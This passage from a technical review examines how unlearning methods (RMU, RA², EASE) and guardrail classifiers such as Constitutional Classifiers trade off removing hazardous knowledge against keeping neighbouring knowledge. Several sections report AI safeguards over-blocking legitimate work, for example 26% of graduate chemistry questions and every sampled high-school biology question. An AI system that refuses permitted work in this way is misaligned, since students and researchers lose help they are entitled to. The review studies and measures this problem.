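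A more recent method, PAVA, removes facts about particular people from models that handle both images and text. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) compares methods with and without retain data on Qwen3-VL-8B. On the three measures of retained performance, PAVA scored 0.695, 75.1 and 64.5, and NPO without retain data scored 0.571, 62.1 and 53.5. Taking the better of two methods with retain data on each measure gives 0.702, 84.2 and 70.2. PAVA closed most of the gap on the first measure and less of it on the other two.

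### Where SHRED's retain target comes from

SHRED has a retain term but no retain set. At half the eligible positions in every forget text, it trains the model to match the original model's own prediction. Like the WikiText penalty in RMU, this is a general preservation term, but it doesn't require collecting extra text. When Hu and colleagues removed it by suppressing every position, the trade-off between forgetting and retention got worse.

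However, nobody has named a capability to keep, and the way the method chooses tokens does little to protect adjacent science. It protects tokens that are easy to predict, such as grammar and stock phrases. Technical terms are hard to predict, so they tend to go unprotected, although school biology and pathogen research share many of them. The loss on TOFU's remaining authors fits this pattern. RWKU includes questions about people related to the forgotten ones, but Hu and colleagues' utility score for that benchmark combines only general tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and fluency.

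SHRED therefore refutes the claim that unlearning needs a retain set, at least where the developer can list the texts to remove. It does not refute the strong form of the claim about explicit retain targets, because the one adjacent capability in these tests suffered. Developers also need some idea of what to keep when they choose between SHRED's two variants and adjust P by experiment, because they can judge the trade-off only by measuring something they want the model to retain.

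## Choosing what goes into the retain set

A retain set can contain ordinary text or text close to the subject the model should forget. For example, a developer who wants to keep school biology might choose biology papers. Li and colleagues collected such papers for the WMDP benchmark but used encyclopedia articles instead.

### Why the WMDP team set its own corpora aside

The team built one retain corpus for each subject it planned to unlearn. For biology, it sampled papers across general biology from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. It left out every paper in the forget set and used keywords to exclude the dangerous topics. For computing, it searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for six phrases, including "data structures", "operating systems" and "web development".

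Li and colleagues found that CUT, their unlearning method, worked better when the retain text differed clearly in content from the forget text. With similar text, the model could relearn what it was supposed to lose, so they chose WikiText. They give no scores for this comparison, but they released the unused corpora and encouraged others to use them to make unlearning more precise.

The table shows what happened to the MMLU sections closest to the removed subjects in two models. A model that guesses scores 25%.

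| MMLU section | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3% → 64.6% | 88.2% → 81.9% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 22.9% | 56.6% → 27.7% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 47.0% | 67.0% → 52.0% |
| Computer security | 63.0% → 50.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% |
| All 57 subjects | 58.5% → 57.0% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

Both models lost nearly all their measurable knowledge of introductory virology. In Zephyr, the damage was mostly limited to that subject and computer security. Yi, the larger model, also lost 15 points in college computer science, a subject far removed from hacking. The two computing sections have only 100 questions each, so Zephyr's three-point drop in computer science amounts to three questions, but Yi's losses are too large to attribute to chance.

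Li and colleagues also used CUT to remove ordinary school subjects from Zephyr. Removing law lowered the jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 32.4%, and removing economics lowered the econometrics score from 45.6% to 36.8%. Removing physics barely changed the mathematics score (34.6% to 33.5%), but that score was already low.

Using the subject-specific corpora in the retain set might not have preserved knowledge of virology and computer security. None of the six search phrases for the computing corpus concerns security, and the keywords excluded from the biology corpus included "dual-use virology" and "viral vector research". The corpora therefore mainly covered subjects like college biology, which were retained fairly well without them. A developer who wants to keep introductory virology has to put virology in the retain set, because "general biology" may not include it.

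### Three kinds of neighbour

Researchers have studied retain data most closely in *entity-level unlearning*, which *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) defines as removing all knowledge of a person, institution or book series, not just particular facts. If the model should forget the answer to "Which mutation helps influenza spread between mammals?", questions outside the forget set can be neighbours of that question in different ways.

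- A **direct neighbour** concerns something linked to the forgotten subject, such as "Why does the influenza vaccine change every year?"
- An **indirect neighbour** is linked to it only through something else. "How does the measles vaccine produce immunity?" is connected to influenza through vaccines.
- A **syntactic neighbour** has the same sentence pattern and an unrelated subject, as in "Which ingredient helps dough rise in the oven?"

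Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that unlearning harmed syntactic neighbours most, rather than the direct neighbours one would expect. A likely reason is that forget sets about people repeat a few question patterns, so training the model not to answer those questions also trains it not to answer others with the same patterns. Adding syntactic neighbours to the retain set protected them, and it protected the other retained questions about as well as, or better than, other choices of retain data.

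This result may not carry over to the WMDP forget set, which contains documents, not questions. The nearest equivalent of a syntactic neighbour there would be a harmless paper with the same layout and laboratory writing style, perhaps one on brewing yeast. The benign lectures and exams in O'Brien and colleagues' training set served a similar purpose.

Covering direct neighbours takes a lot of data. *Opt-Out* (2024) introduced a dataset for removing 20 entities, each with a popular Wikipedia page. The dataset covers 144 neighbouring entities and contains 90,954 retain samples, nearly six for every forget sample.

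### Replacing neighbours with Wikipedia text

Li, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026) compared the two kinds of retain data directly in *From Anchors to Supervision*. They repeatedly asked a model what it associated with a public figure, and used its answers to generate both forget questions and neighbour questions. For Taylor Swift, for example, one neighbour question was about a 2014 album and had the answer "Ed Sheeran". They then replaced the neighbour questions with Wikipedia data and left the forget questions unchanged.

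On Llama-2-7B, averaged over eight public figures, the replacement lowered the score on neighbours by 1.9 percentage points with GradDiff and by 1.3 points with a version that used a KL retain term. Forgetting was only 0.3 to 0.5 points stronger with the Wikipedia data.

Neighbour data therefore helped only a little. The original model scored 69.0% on neighbours, and the two methods still lost 10.6 and 7.4 points with neighbour data in the retain set, only about 15% less than they lost with Wikipedia text. Plain gradient ascent, with no retain data, did slightly better than the KL version with neighbour data, scoring 63.8% on neighbours against 61.6% and forgetting slightly more. The learning rates and training lengths differed, so this isn't a fair test of whether retain data helps, but it suggests that training settings can matter more than the choice of retain text.

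### Forty examples chosen by three rules

A much larger effect appears in an experiment by Cong and colleagues, whose method, EASE, leaves the original model alone and corrects its output. It trains two small assistant models. The deletion assistant learns the forget set together with the retain examples closest to it, and the compensation assistant learns only those close retain examples. When the main model scores the possible next tokens, EASE computes

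corrected score = original score − β₁ · deletion score + β₂ · compensation score,

with both weights typically at 0.8. The subtraction removes the forgotten facts and some of their surroundings, and the addition is meant to put the surroundings back.

EASE converts every question into a vector and ranks each retain question by its similarity to the nearest forget question. This finds the close examples without anyone having to list them. Cong and colleagues tested this rule on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, by picking 40 examples in each of three ways. The table shows how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

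| How EASE chose the 40 examples | Authors to forget | Authors to keep | Overall utility (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the forget set | 36.1 | 79.2 | 0.73 |
| At random | 3.3 | 4.1 | 0.26 |
| Most distant | 2.3 | 3.3 | 0.24 |

With random or distant examples in the retain set, the model could no longer answer questions about any of the authors, which is the only reason those examples look better at forgetting. A model trained without the forgotten authors scores 39.3 on questions about them, because a fluent guess shares some words with the right answer. With the nearest examples, the model scored almost the same on those questions. But these examples didn't fully preserve its knowledge of the other authors, on whom the original model had scored 98.2.

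This is strong evidence that EASE needs nearby examples. It's weaker evidence about retain sets in general, because these 40 examples define what both assistants learn, whereas a retain set usually just adds a penalty. Every candidate was a question about an invented author, so even the "most distant" examples were closer to the forget set than Wikipedia text would be. The similarity rule can also select only from the developer's pool, so if the pool contains no virology, the nearest examples will be about something else.

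### When a prompt mentions the forgotten subject

The experiments so far test neighbouring knowledge with standalone questions. A harmless question can also come with a mention of the forgotten subject, as when a student asks about chlorophyll in a conversation that began with biosecurity. In *RA2*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measure how well a model handles such questions, a property they call *forget-adjacent utility*.

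Let s(x) be the model's score on a benign question x, and let T(x; c) be the same question with some context c from the forgotten subject added. The context must leave the question and its correct answer unchanged. Averaging over questions and contexts gives

- ordinary utility: U = E[s(x)]
- forget-adjacent utility: U_adj = E[s(T(x; c))]
- the gap: U − U_adj.

Ling and colleagues add the context in three ways. In one test, they replace a wrong answer option in an MMLU question with a term from the forgotten subject. For example, "SARS-CoV-2" becomes an answer option in a question about the definition of a keloid, a kind of scar. In another, they put a complete WMDP question and its answer before the MMLU question. The mildest test adds only a label, such as "biosecurity risk", above a question that may be about an unrelated subject, such as accounting.

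RMU, the later form of CUT, does badly on these tests. In the comparison Ling and colleagues highlight, a Zephyr-7B model treated with RMU still scored 56.4% on MMLU, but 29.4% when a WMDP question came before the MMLU question. Asked which pigment makes plants green, the model answered chlorophyll. When the same question followed a note that the prompt came from a biosecurity review and needed no operational instructions, it answered "This is a saaaa".

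The probable cause is RMU's forget term, which pushes activations on dangerous text in a random direction, producing activations that the network's later layers have never had to process. A harmless prompt that mentions biosecurity partly triggers the same shift, so the later layers can no longer process the harmless part of the prompt either.

### Moving forgotten text towards ordinary text

Ling and colleagues' method, RA² (retain-anchored attraction), moves the activations somewhere the later layers can handle:

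1. It runs the retain text through the model and stores 5,000 activation vectors from one layer as "anchors", initially choosing vectors that are far apart so that they cover the range of ordinary text.
2. For each token of forget text, it finds the few nearest anchors, three in Zephyr, and gives the closest ones the most weight.
3. It trains the model to turn the token's activation vector h towards those anchors. The loss is the sum of αⱼ · (1 − cos(h, rⱼ)), where rⱼ is an anchor and αⱼ its weight.
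4. One layer higher, a retain term penalises any change in the activations on retain text.

Training continually updates the anchors, using only retain text. As a result, dangerous text ends up being represented to the rest of the network like some nearby piece of ordinary text. The table gives average scores over ten runs on Zephyr-7B. RMU-LAT is RMU with adversarial training.

| Method | Dangerous biology | MMLU | MMLU, one option replaced | MMLU after a WMDP question |
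|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 58.1% | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| GradDiff | 27.6% | 50.8% | 47.3% | 27.1% |
| RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6% | 57.5% | 46.7% | 24.5% |
| RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 56.9% | 42.2% |

(The original model does better with an option replaced, presumably because the intruding term is easy to rule out.)

The highlighted run of RA² scored 56.6% on MMLU and 43.0% after a WMDP question, so it avoided about half of RMU's loss at the same general utility. Most of this improvement seems to come from pushing activations toward the anchors rather than away from them. When Ling and colleagues reversed the direction, MMLU and forgetting stayed about the same, but the score after a WMDP question fell to 24.0%.

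However, part of RA²'s lead over RMU comes from forgetting slightly less. With a stronger push, RA² lowered average accuracy on dangerous biology and security questions to 28.1%, close to RMU's 27.6%, but its MMLU score after a WMDP question dropped to 32.6%, only three points above RMU's. A version with 2,000 anchors balanced the two better, scoring 28.6% on the dangerous questions and 39.4% on MMLU after one of them. RA²'s advantage is probably real but quite sensitive to the settings.

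Results were also less clear on a second model, Qwen3-8B. RA² scored 66.6% on MMLU and 50.6% after a WMDP question, both higher than RMU's 57.3% and 44.5%. But adding the WMDP question lowered RA²'s score by 16.0 points and RMU's by 12.8, so RA² did worse on Ling and colleagues' own measure of the gap.

### What 25 examples of WikiText can show

The retain data for RA² is all WikiText, none of which describes subjects closely related to the forgotten ones, and apparently not much of it is necessary. Ling and colleagues trained Zephyr with smaller and smaller subsets of a 500-example set, repeating examples to keep the total number constant.

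| Distinct WikiText examples | MMLU | MMLU, one option replaced | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6% | 56.7% | 41.8% |
| 250 | 52.9% | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 58.3% | 52.0% |
| 50 | 54.9% | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| 25 | 56.0% | 58.1% | 51.8% |

The last column is suspicious, because there is no obvious reason for a model to keep ten points more of its ability with 25 passages from Wikipedia in the retain set than with 500. If 25 do protect benign behaviour near the forgotten subject as well as 500, describing that subject's neighbours looks like wasted effort.

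One possible explanation is that the models with less retain data also forgot less. The published results for these runs don't include accuracy on dangerous questions, so we can't rule this out, and the other experiments make it plausible. When Ling and colleagues cut the strength of the push by a third, the score after a WMDP question rose from 44.6% to 53.9%, but average accuracy on dangerous questions also rose, from 30.6% to 49.7%. When they kept the anchors fixed during training, the score after a WMDP question was 49.5% and accuracy on dangerous biology questions was 41.2%. Wherever they report both figures for RA² alone on Zephyr, every score above 45% after a WMDP question comes with at least 41% accuracy on dangerous biology.

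A high score doesn't require weak forgetting, since NPO combined with RA²'s anchors scored 49.1% with only 29.8% accuracy on dangerous questions. The runs with 25 to 100 examples may have a similar balance, but their accuracy on dangerous questions hasn't been published, so they don't show that 25 examples are enough for a safety filter.

The results on the test labeled "biosecurity risk" point the other way, with the score falling from 56.3% with 500 examples to 48.4% with 25. This is also weak evidence, because the test seems to be small. The published scores for individual runs are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that it has 64 questions. The drop would then be five questions.

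A more basic limit is that these tests don't measure whether the model still knows subjects closely related to the forgotten one. They take questions from across MMLU, including abstract algebra and accounting, and check whether mentioning the forgotten subject disrupts the answer. A model could pass all three tests without knowing any virology, and the main results give no separate scores for virology or college biology, the sections where CUT's losses varied so much.

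RA² weakens one argument for explicit retain targets. It used the same kind of general retain text as RMU but changed where the forget term sends the activations. This repaired a good part of RMU's failures near the forgotten subject, even though those failures look like the result of an incomplete retain set. A developer who sees such failures should try a different forget term before collecting retain text on neighbouring subjects. RA² offers no comparable evidence that changing the forget term would restore lost knowledge of a neighbouring subject.

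### Retain data that is too close

Text very close to the forgotten subject can also preserve what the developer wants to remove. CUT's loss shows how. For a piece of text that appears equally often in the forget set and the retain set, training minimises

‖h − (h₀ + c·v)‖² + α‖h − h₀‖²,

where h₀ is the original activation, c·v is the intended displacement and α is the weight of the retain term. The minimum is at

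h = h₀ + c·v / (1 + α),

so the activation moves only 1/(1 + α) of the intended distance. Li and colleagues set α to 7 for Yi and 5,000 for Zephyr. At those values the shared text would move an eighth of the way in Yi and practically not at all in Zephyr. A real neighbour shares only some of its content with the forget set, so the conflict is milder, but it works in the same direction. The developer could lower α, but that would also weaken the protection of everything else.

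An experiment on relearning may show that retain data can preserve dangerous knowledge even when the two are only loosely related. Li and colleagues applied CUT to Mistral-7B and then trained the model further on computing text, which restored its performance on the dangerous security questions. They write that this text was the retain corpus, built from searches such as "operating systems" and "web development", but according to the chart's caption it was the forget set. If their description is correct, ordinary programming text was enough to bring back knowledge of hacking, and using the same text as a retain set could well have stopped the model from losing it. If the caption is correct, we can learn little about retain data from the result.

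Developers can lower the risk by excluding the closest material, as Li and colleagues did with their keywords. Li, Zhang and colleagues drew neighbour questions only from chains of associations that didn't include the person to be forgotten. Any such exclusion also removes some of the adjacent material that most needs protection.

Cong and colleagues give a lower bound on the error caused by suppressing facts that belong in both the forget set and the retain set. Suppose a model retrained without the forget set would still give a group of answers a total probability of ρ, because other texts support them, and unlearning limits their total probability to at most ε. The two models' predictions must then differ by at least ρ − ε. For example, if a pathogen paper and a school textbook both explain how a virus enters a cell, the retrained model might give that explanation a probability of 0.7.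 Suppressing it to 0.05 creates an error of at least 0.65, however well the developer chose the retain set. If the fact is dangerous enough, the developer may want that error, because matching the retrained model, which learned the fact from the textbook, would leave the danger in place.

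## Training classifiers that block requests and answers

A guardrail classifier leaves the main model unchanged, so a developer can try out descriptions of what to preserve much more easily than in pretraining or unlearning. The most direct test of whether such a description helps came from Sharma and colleagues' work on Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic introduced in January 2025 to stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons.

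### Writing the rules

For their main experiments, Sharma and colleagues wrote a constitution about chemical weapons. The harmful rules cover acquiring, producing and using the most tightly restricted chemicals, as well as evading the controls on them. The harmless list is far longer and has three groups:

- About 40 topics in harmless chemistry, including cooking, water purification, batteries, common medicines and high-school laboratory work.
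- Harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as phishing scams and Ponzi schemes. The classifier should let these through because its only job is to detect chemical weapons.
- Harmless requests outside chemistry, such as gardening advice and study techniques.

Some entries in the last group, such as "increasing concentration when working" and "scaling up production of agriculture", use the chemical production vocabulary of the harmful rules in innocent senses. They work like the syntactic neighbours in unlearning, and presumably keep the classifier from treating a word such as "concentration" as a sign of harm.

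### Generating examples and training

The team turned the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A language model with no training to refuse wrote requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second model removed refusals, which would otherwise have entered the data as supposed examples of harmful or harmless content.
3. The team varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and combining them with known *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.
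4. They added a fixed pool of ordinary benign requests and answers, which came from contractors and not from customers' conversations.

They then fine-tuned one language model to classify requests and another to classify answers. Starting from a model that had only been pretrained worked best. Models that already had safety training did worse, probably because that training had taught them a different definition of harm. For example, such a model may classify all talk of explosives as harmful, while the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

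The answer classifier predicts at each token whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. The service can't take back a decision to stop an answer, so what matters is the highest score so far:

score after T tokens = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_T),

where p_t is the predicted probability of harm at token t. One mistaken spike is enough to block the rest of a harmless answer, which puts long answers at greater risk. If an answer had 100 independent stretches, each with a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the chance of blocking it would be about 1%.

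### Setting the thresholds

Sharma and colleagues searched for the combination of request and answer thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts while staying within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could block at most 5% of single-turn requests and raise the refusal rate in longer conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points. On OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that look dangerous, they could raise the refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points.

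This is the Neyman–Pearson approach. But none of the three limits is specific to chemistry, so a pair of thresholds could meet all of them and still block a large share of chemists' questions.

An early prototype, which covered a wider range of weapons and put robustness first, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version for the same purpose had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The harmless list was part of the improvement, though the paper says in one place that it was expanded and in another that it was added. The team also recalibrated the thresholds, used more data and varied it in more ways, so nobody can tell how much the list contributed.

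In preliminary experiments, the researchers reduced false positives by checking which harmless topics a classifier tended to refuse, adding those topics to the list and retraining. A designer therefore doesn't have to think of every harmless topic in advance, as long as somebody reviews the mistakes.

### Removing the harmless list

To measure what the list contributed, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers without the examples they had generated from it, but kept the fixed pool of benign requests and answers in the training data. The experiment therefore compares a described retain target plus a general sample (the third level of specification) with the general sample alone (the second level). It doesn't show what happens when a classifier is trained on no benign examples.

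Including the described examples improved robustness by over 40% at a calibrated false-positive level. Because the experiment held false positives down, leaving the examples out led to more missed attacks. A classifier that gives harmless requests high scores needs a higher threshold to stay within its false-positive limit, so it lets more harmful requests through. A developer who skips the harmless list to concentrate on safety may therefore build a less safe filter.

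This is strong evidence that a general sample was not enough for this classifier. The reason is less clear, because the removed examples differed from the pool in more than their topics. A language model had written them, and the team had translated, paraphrased and disguised them in much the same way as the harmful ones. Without them, the classifier could have learned to treat machine-written or disguised text as a sign of harm. The amount of training data apparently fell as well, and classifiers in the same paper improved with more data.

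A second experiment removed one group of harmless categories at a time. Every removal made the classifiers worse, particularly the answer classifier, but no single group mattered most for both. Removing categories such as gardening advice also hurt, whereas one would expect removing harmless chemistry to do the most damage if the list worked mainly by protecting adjacent capabilities. The benefit seems to come partly from describing the whole range of harmless requests in the same form as the harmful ones.

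Both experiments measured robustness, so they don't show how many more chemistry questions a classifier blocks when its designer leaves harmless chemistry off the list, the number a developer worried about over-removal would most like to know.

### Benign examples that were too close

Sharma and colleagues also found that some benign examples can harm a classifier's training. Data from *automated red teaming*, in which a language model invents new attacks, had improved their prototype classifiers. They left this data out when training the later chemistry classifiers because its supposedly benign examples were too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier. They advise developers to check that benign queries don't come close to the boundary between benign and harmful.

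The trouble here is probably with the labels, although the advice seems to contradict the case for adjacent examples. If half the examples of some kind of request are labelled harmful and the other half benign, a classifier can do no better than score them all at 0.5. Close examples help only if the rules make clear which side they belong on and the labels follow the rules. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open classifier built from similar rule files, does use close examples, pairing every harmful subcategory with a benign counterpart that uses the same vocabulary. The advice against close examples comes from preliminary work, and the team say they haven't tested all their tips rigorously.

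### Who gets blocked

The finished chemistry classifiers helped Claude block 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. They hindered some legitimate users much more than others, depending on what those users asked about.

| Test | Closest audience | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | General users | 0.38 points more refusals |
| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | People with everyday chemistry questions | 3.4% more |
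| MMLU chemistry questions | School and college students | 1.50% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | Graduate students and researchers | 26.05% |

(GPQA is a set of very difficult science questions, at about the level of a doctorate.)

The first figure amounts to about 19 extra refusals. The second is in addition to the 3.6% of chemistry conversations that Claude refused by itself. Some of the extra blocks in the second figure may have been justified, because the paper calls the conversations benign but the selection step it describes only checked whether they were about chemistry.

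The average refusal rate for general users is almost no guide to how often a classifier blocks researchers. If questions like those in GPQA made up 1% of traffic, blocking 26.05% of them would add only 0.26 points to the overall refusal rate, so a developer could measure an increase of 0.38 points while the classifier blocked a quarter of advanced chemistry questions.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate on GPQA to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry. In their experiments, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer chemistry questions at the same level of robustness. But they fixed robustness at 20% for this comparison, far below the finished system's level, so the trend may be weaker when the classifier has to catch nearly every attack.

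Another explanation may be the uneven coverage of the harmless list. It covers household, industrial and school chemistry thoroughly, but has only a few more advanced entries, such as spectroscopy and nanomaterials. MMLU questions are close to topics on the list, while many GPQA questions probably are not. Both explanations could be true. Adding graduate chemistry to the list and retraining a classifier of the same size would show how much the list's coverage matters.

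### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic describe a successor that refused 0.05% of general traffic in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It still learns from examples generated from a constitution, but judges conversations in two stages. The first is a *linear probe*, a very cheap classifier that reads the main model's own activations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model, which looks at the request and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

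final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score.

The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a second check. The team also trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, which makes an isolated spike less likely to block a harmless answer.

The table compares the successor with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design and two intermediate systems. A high-risk failure is an attack that obtained substantial answers to more than five of the test's eight forbidden questions.

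| System | High-risk failures per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals in general traffic | Relative compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, no probe | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with probe | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate by comparing the new 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points in the original paper. Those figures come from different constitutions, models and periods. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design, which is a fairer baseline, the drop is about 32%. The two intermediate systems refused even less, so the final version's main advantage is its low compute use. Its lead in robustness over them is uncertain because it is based on a single failure in about 198,000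 queries.

The probe may also over-block scientists. When the team tested it separately, it flagged more benign scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did. The overall rate of 0.05% doesn't rule out heavy over-blocking of this group, because a system could block 26% of questions like those in GPQA and stay within that rate if they made up less than 0.2% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future work could generate examples specifically to teach classifiers the intended boundary.

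### Giving the classifier a policy to read

A developer can also give written rules to a general language model and have it classify each conversation. The developer can then change what gets blocked by editing the rules, without new training data.

Sharma and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a classifier. Their trained classifiers used a smaller model but stopped more attacks and added fewer refusals. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the two kinds of classifier had different descriptions of harmless content. The published prompt for the simplest prompted version describes the harm in detail, but deals with harmless content mainly by warning the model not to be overzealous and giving a cake recipe as an example.

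OpenAI trained its gpt-oss-safeguard models to reason from a policy that the developer supplies. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), models classified items under several policies at once, and an item counted only if the model got every policy right. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, and the general model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-reading models for subjects where a developer has too few examples to train on, or where smaller classifiers can't handle the nuances.

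These models do depend on the policy text they are given. When *LPG* (2026) removed the whole policy from three such classifiers, their accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points and they labeled almost everything safe. A test closer to the one on Constitutional Classifiers would remove only the rules on permitted content.

### Training on categories of harm

Many open guardrails start from a list of harms. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a classifier trained on a taxonomy of risks, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a later version with 13 hazard categories. These classifiers are also trained on safe examples, but their categories don't specify which benign subjects to protect.

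*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a "controversial" label for items whose safety depends on the context or the policy. The user chooses whether to treat these items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of classifier with their own, Iris, which scores each item against 14 harm categories. They gave every classifier that takes instructions the policy Iris had learned in training, except Qwen3Guard, which has a built-in policy. The table shows results for users' requests, first at each classifier's default setting and then with a limit on the share of safe requests it could flag.

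| Classifier | Source of policy | Safe requests flagged by default | Harm caught, 5% limit | Harm caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Training | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | Training | 29.3% | 43.2% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | Training | 5.9% | 47.1% | 61.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Prompt | 5.1% | 62.3% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Prompt | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
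| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Prompt | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |

Iris caught the most harm at both limits, but its lead over DeepSeek fell from 32 points at the 5% limit to about one at the 10% limit. DeepSeek seems to interpret the policy about as well, but like other models that reason before answering, it produces scores that cluster near 0 and 1, so a developer can't adjust the threshold finely. Iris also had an advantage because the test was built around its own policy.

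These results show that a classifier can do well without a list of harmless categories, but not that it can do without difficult benign examples, because Iris's training data included prompts from OR-Bench. The limits also apply to safe requests as a whole, so they don't show whether the false positives fall mainly on biologists or chemists. The two Qwen3Guard rows come from a single model, and the fivefold difference in flagged safe requests comes entirely from the treatment of borderline items.

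### Redrawing the boundary in a live system

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers deliberately covered most requests about biology and chemistry. They sent flagged requests to a weaker model, which inconveniences the user less than a refusal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, found that they blocked all 15 high-school biology questions in a sample from MMLU, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The sample is tiny, but the result is to be expected from such a broad rule. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations said they could not fully evaluate the model because of the blocking.

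In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. Students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions benefited most.

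This is good evidence that a developer can correct over-blocking in practice by using a more detailed retain target. But the 85% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became, because Anthropic also chose to allow more. The launch version deliberately blocked nearly all biology, and the new one still blocks some very likely benign requests as a safety margin. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but its announcement includes no miss rate.

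Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives for cybersecurity, partly because of a similar policy change, which now lets users search for software vulnerabilities.

Developers disagree about which requests a model should refuse. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and Brkić (2026) gave 19 models the same biological research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. *BioTIER* (2026), which tested 52 models, reports that a model can be strict about dangerous subjects without refusing biology in general.

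A better description of benign requests may not be enough for some professional work. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker may send the same request, and a classifier that receives only the text has to treat them alike. After the August update, Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers in these fields different access, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* does the same for selected institutions.

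## Erasing a concept from representations and image generators

In linear concept erasure, designers can calculate exactly what they give up by using an explicit retain target and when it helps, which nobody can yet do for a data filter or a guardrail. Most of the evidence comes from fairness research, which usually tries to remove gender while preserving the ability to predict a person's profession from a short biography. Signs of gender and profession occur in the same texts, much as signs of pathogen enhancement and school biology do.

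### From many projections to one

The older method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept. The classifier scores each vector x as w · x, where w is a direction it has learned.
2. Remove the component of every vector that lies along w, so that w · x is always zero.
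3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors labelled as leaning male or female, a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting the label fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered the label 85.0% of the time. LEACE and SPLINCE, two later methods discussed below, also protect only against linear classifiers.

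INLP makes each projection as small as possible but doesn't limit their total effect. The damage grows when the concept is correlated with the task. Ravfogel and colleagues predicted whether tweets were happy or sad after removing information about the writer's dialect, and varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were correlated in the data.

| Happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before INLP | Accuracy after INLP |
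|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% |

Some of this loss is intended, since the original classifier was probably using dialect as a shortcut for predicting sentiment. But the first row suggests that a classifier can reach about 75% without using dialect, so the drop to 66% or 67% probably means that erasure also removed real information about sentiment.

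*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' average vectors, hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other words less. *LEACE* explains why one projection can be enough. Linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector, so an eraser only has to make the averages equal. For a concept with two values, it can do this by removing one direction.

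Many matrices do this, and LEACE uses the one that changes the vectors least. It first "whitens" the data, which means rescaling it so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. It then removes the concept's direction with a perpendicular projection and reverses the whitening. In one formula,

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ),

where μ is the average vector, W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses it, and Q projects onto the concept's direction in the whitened data.

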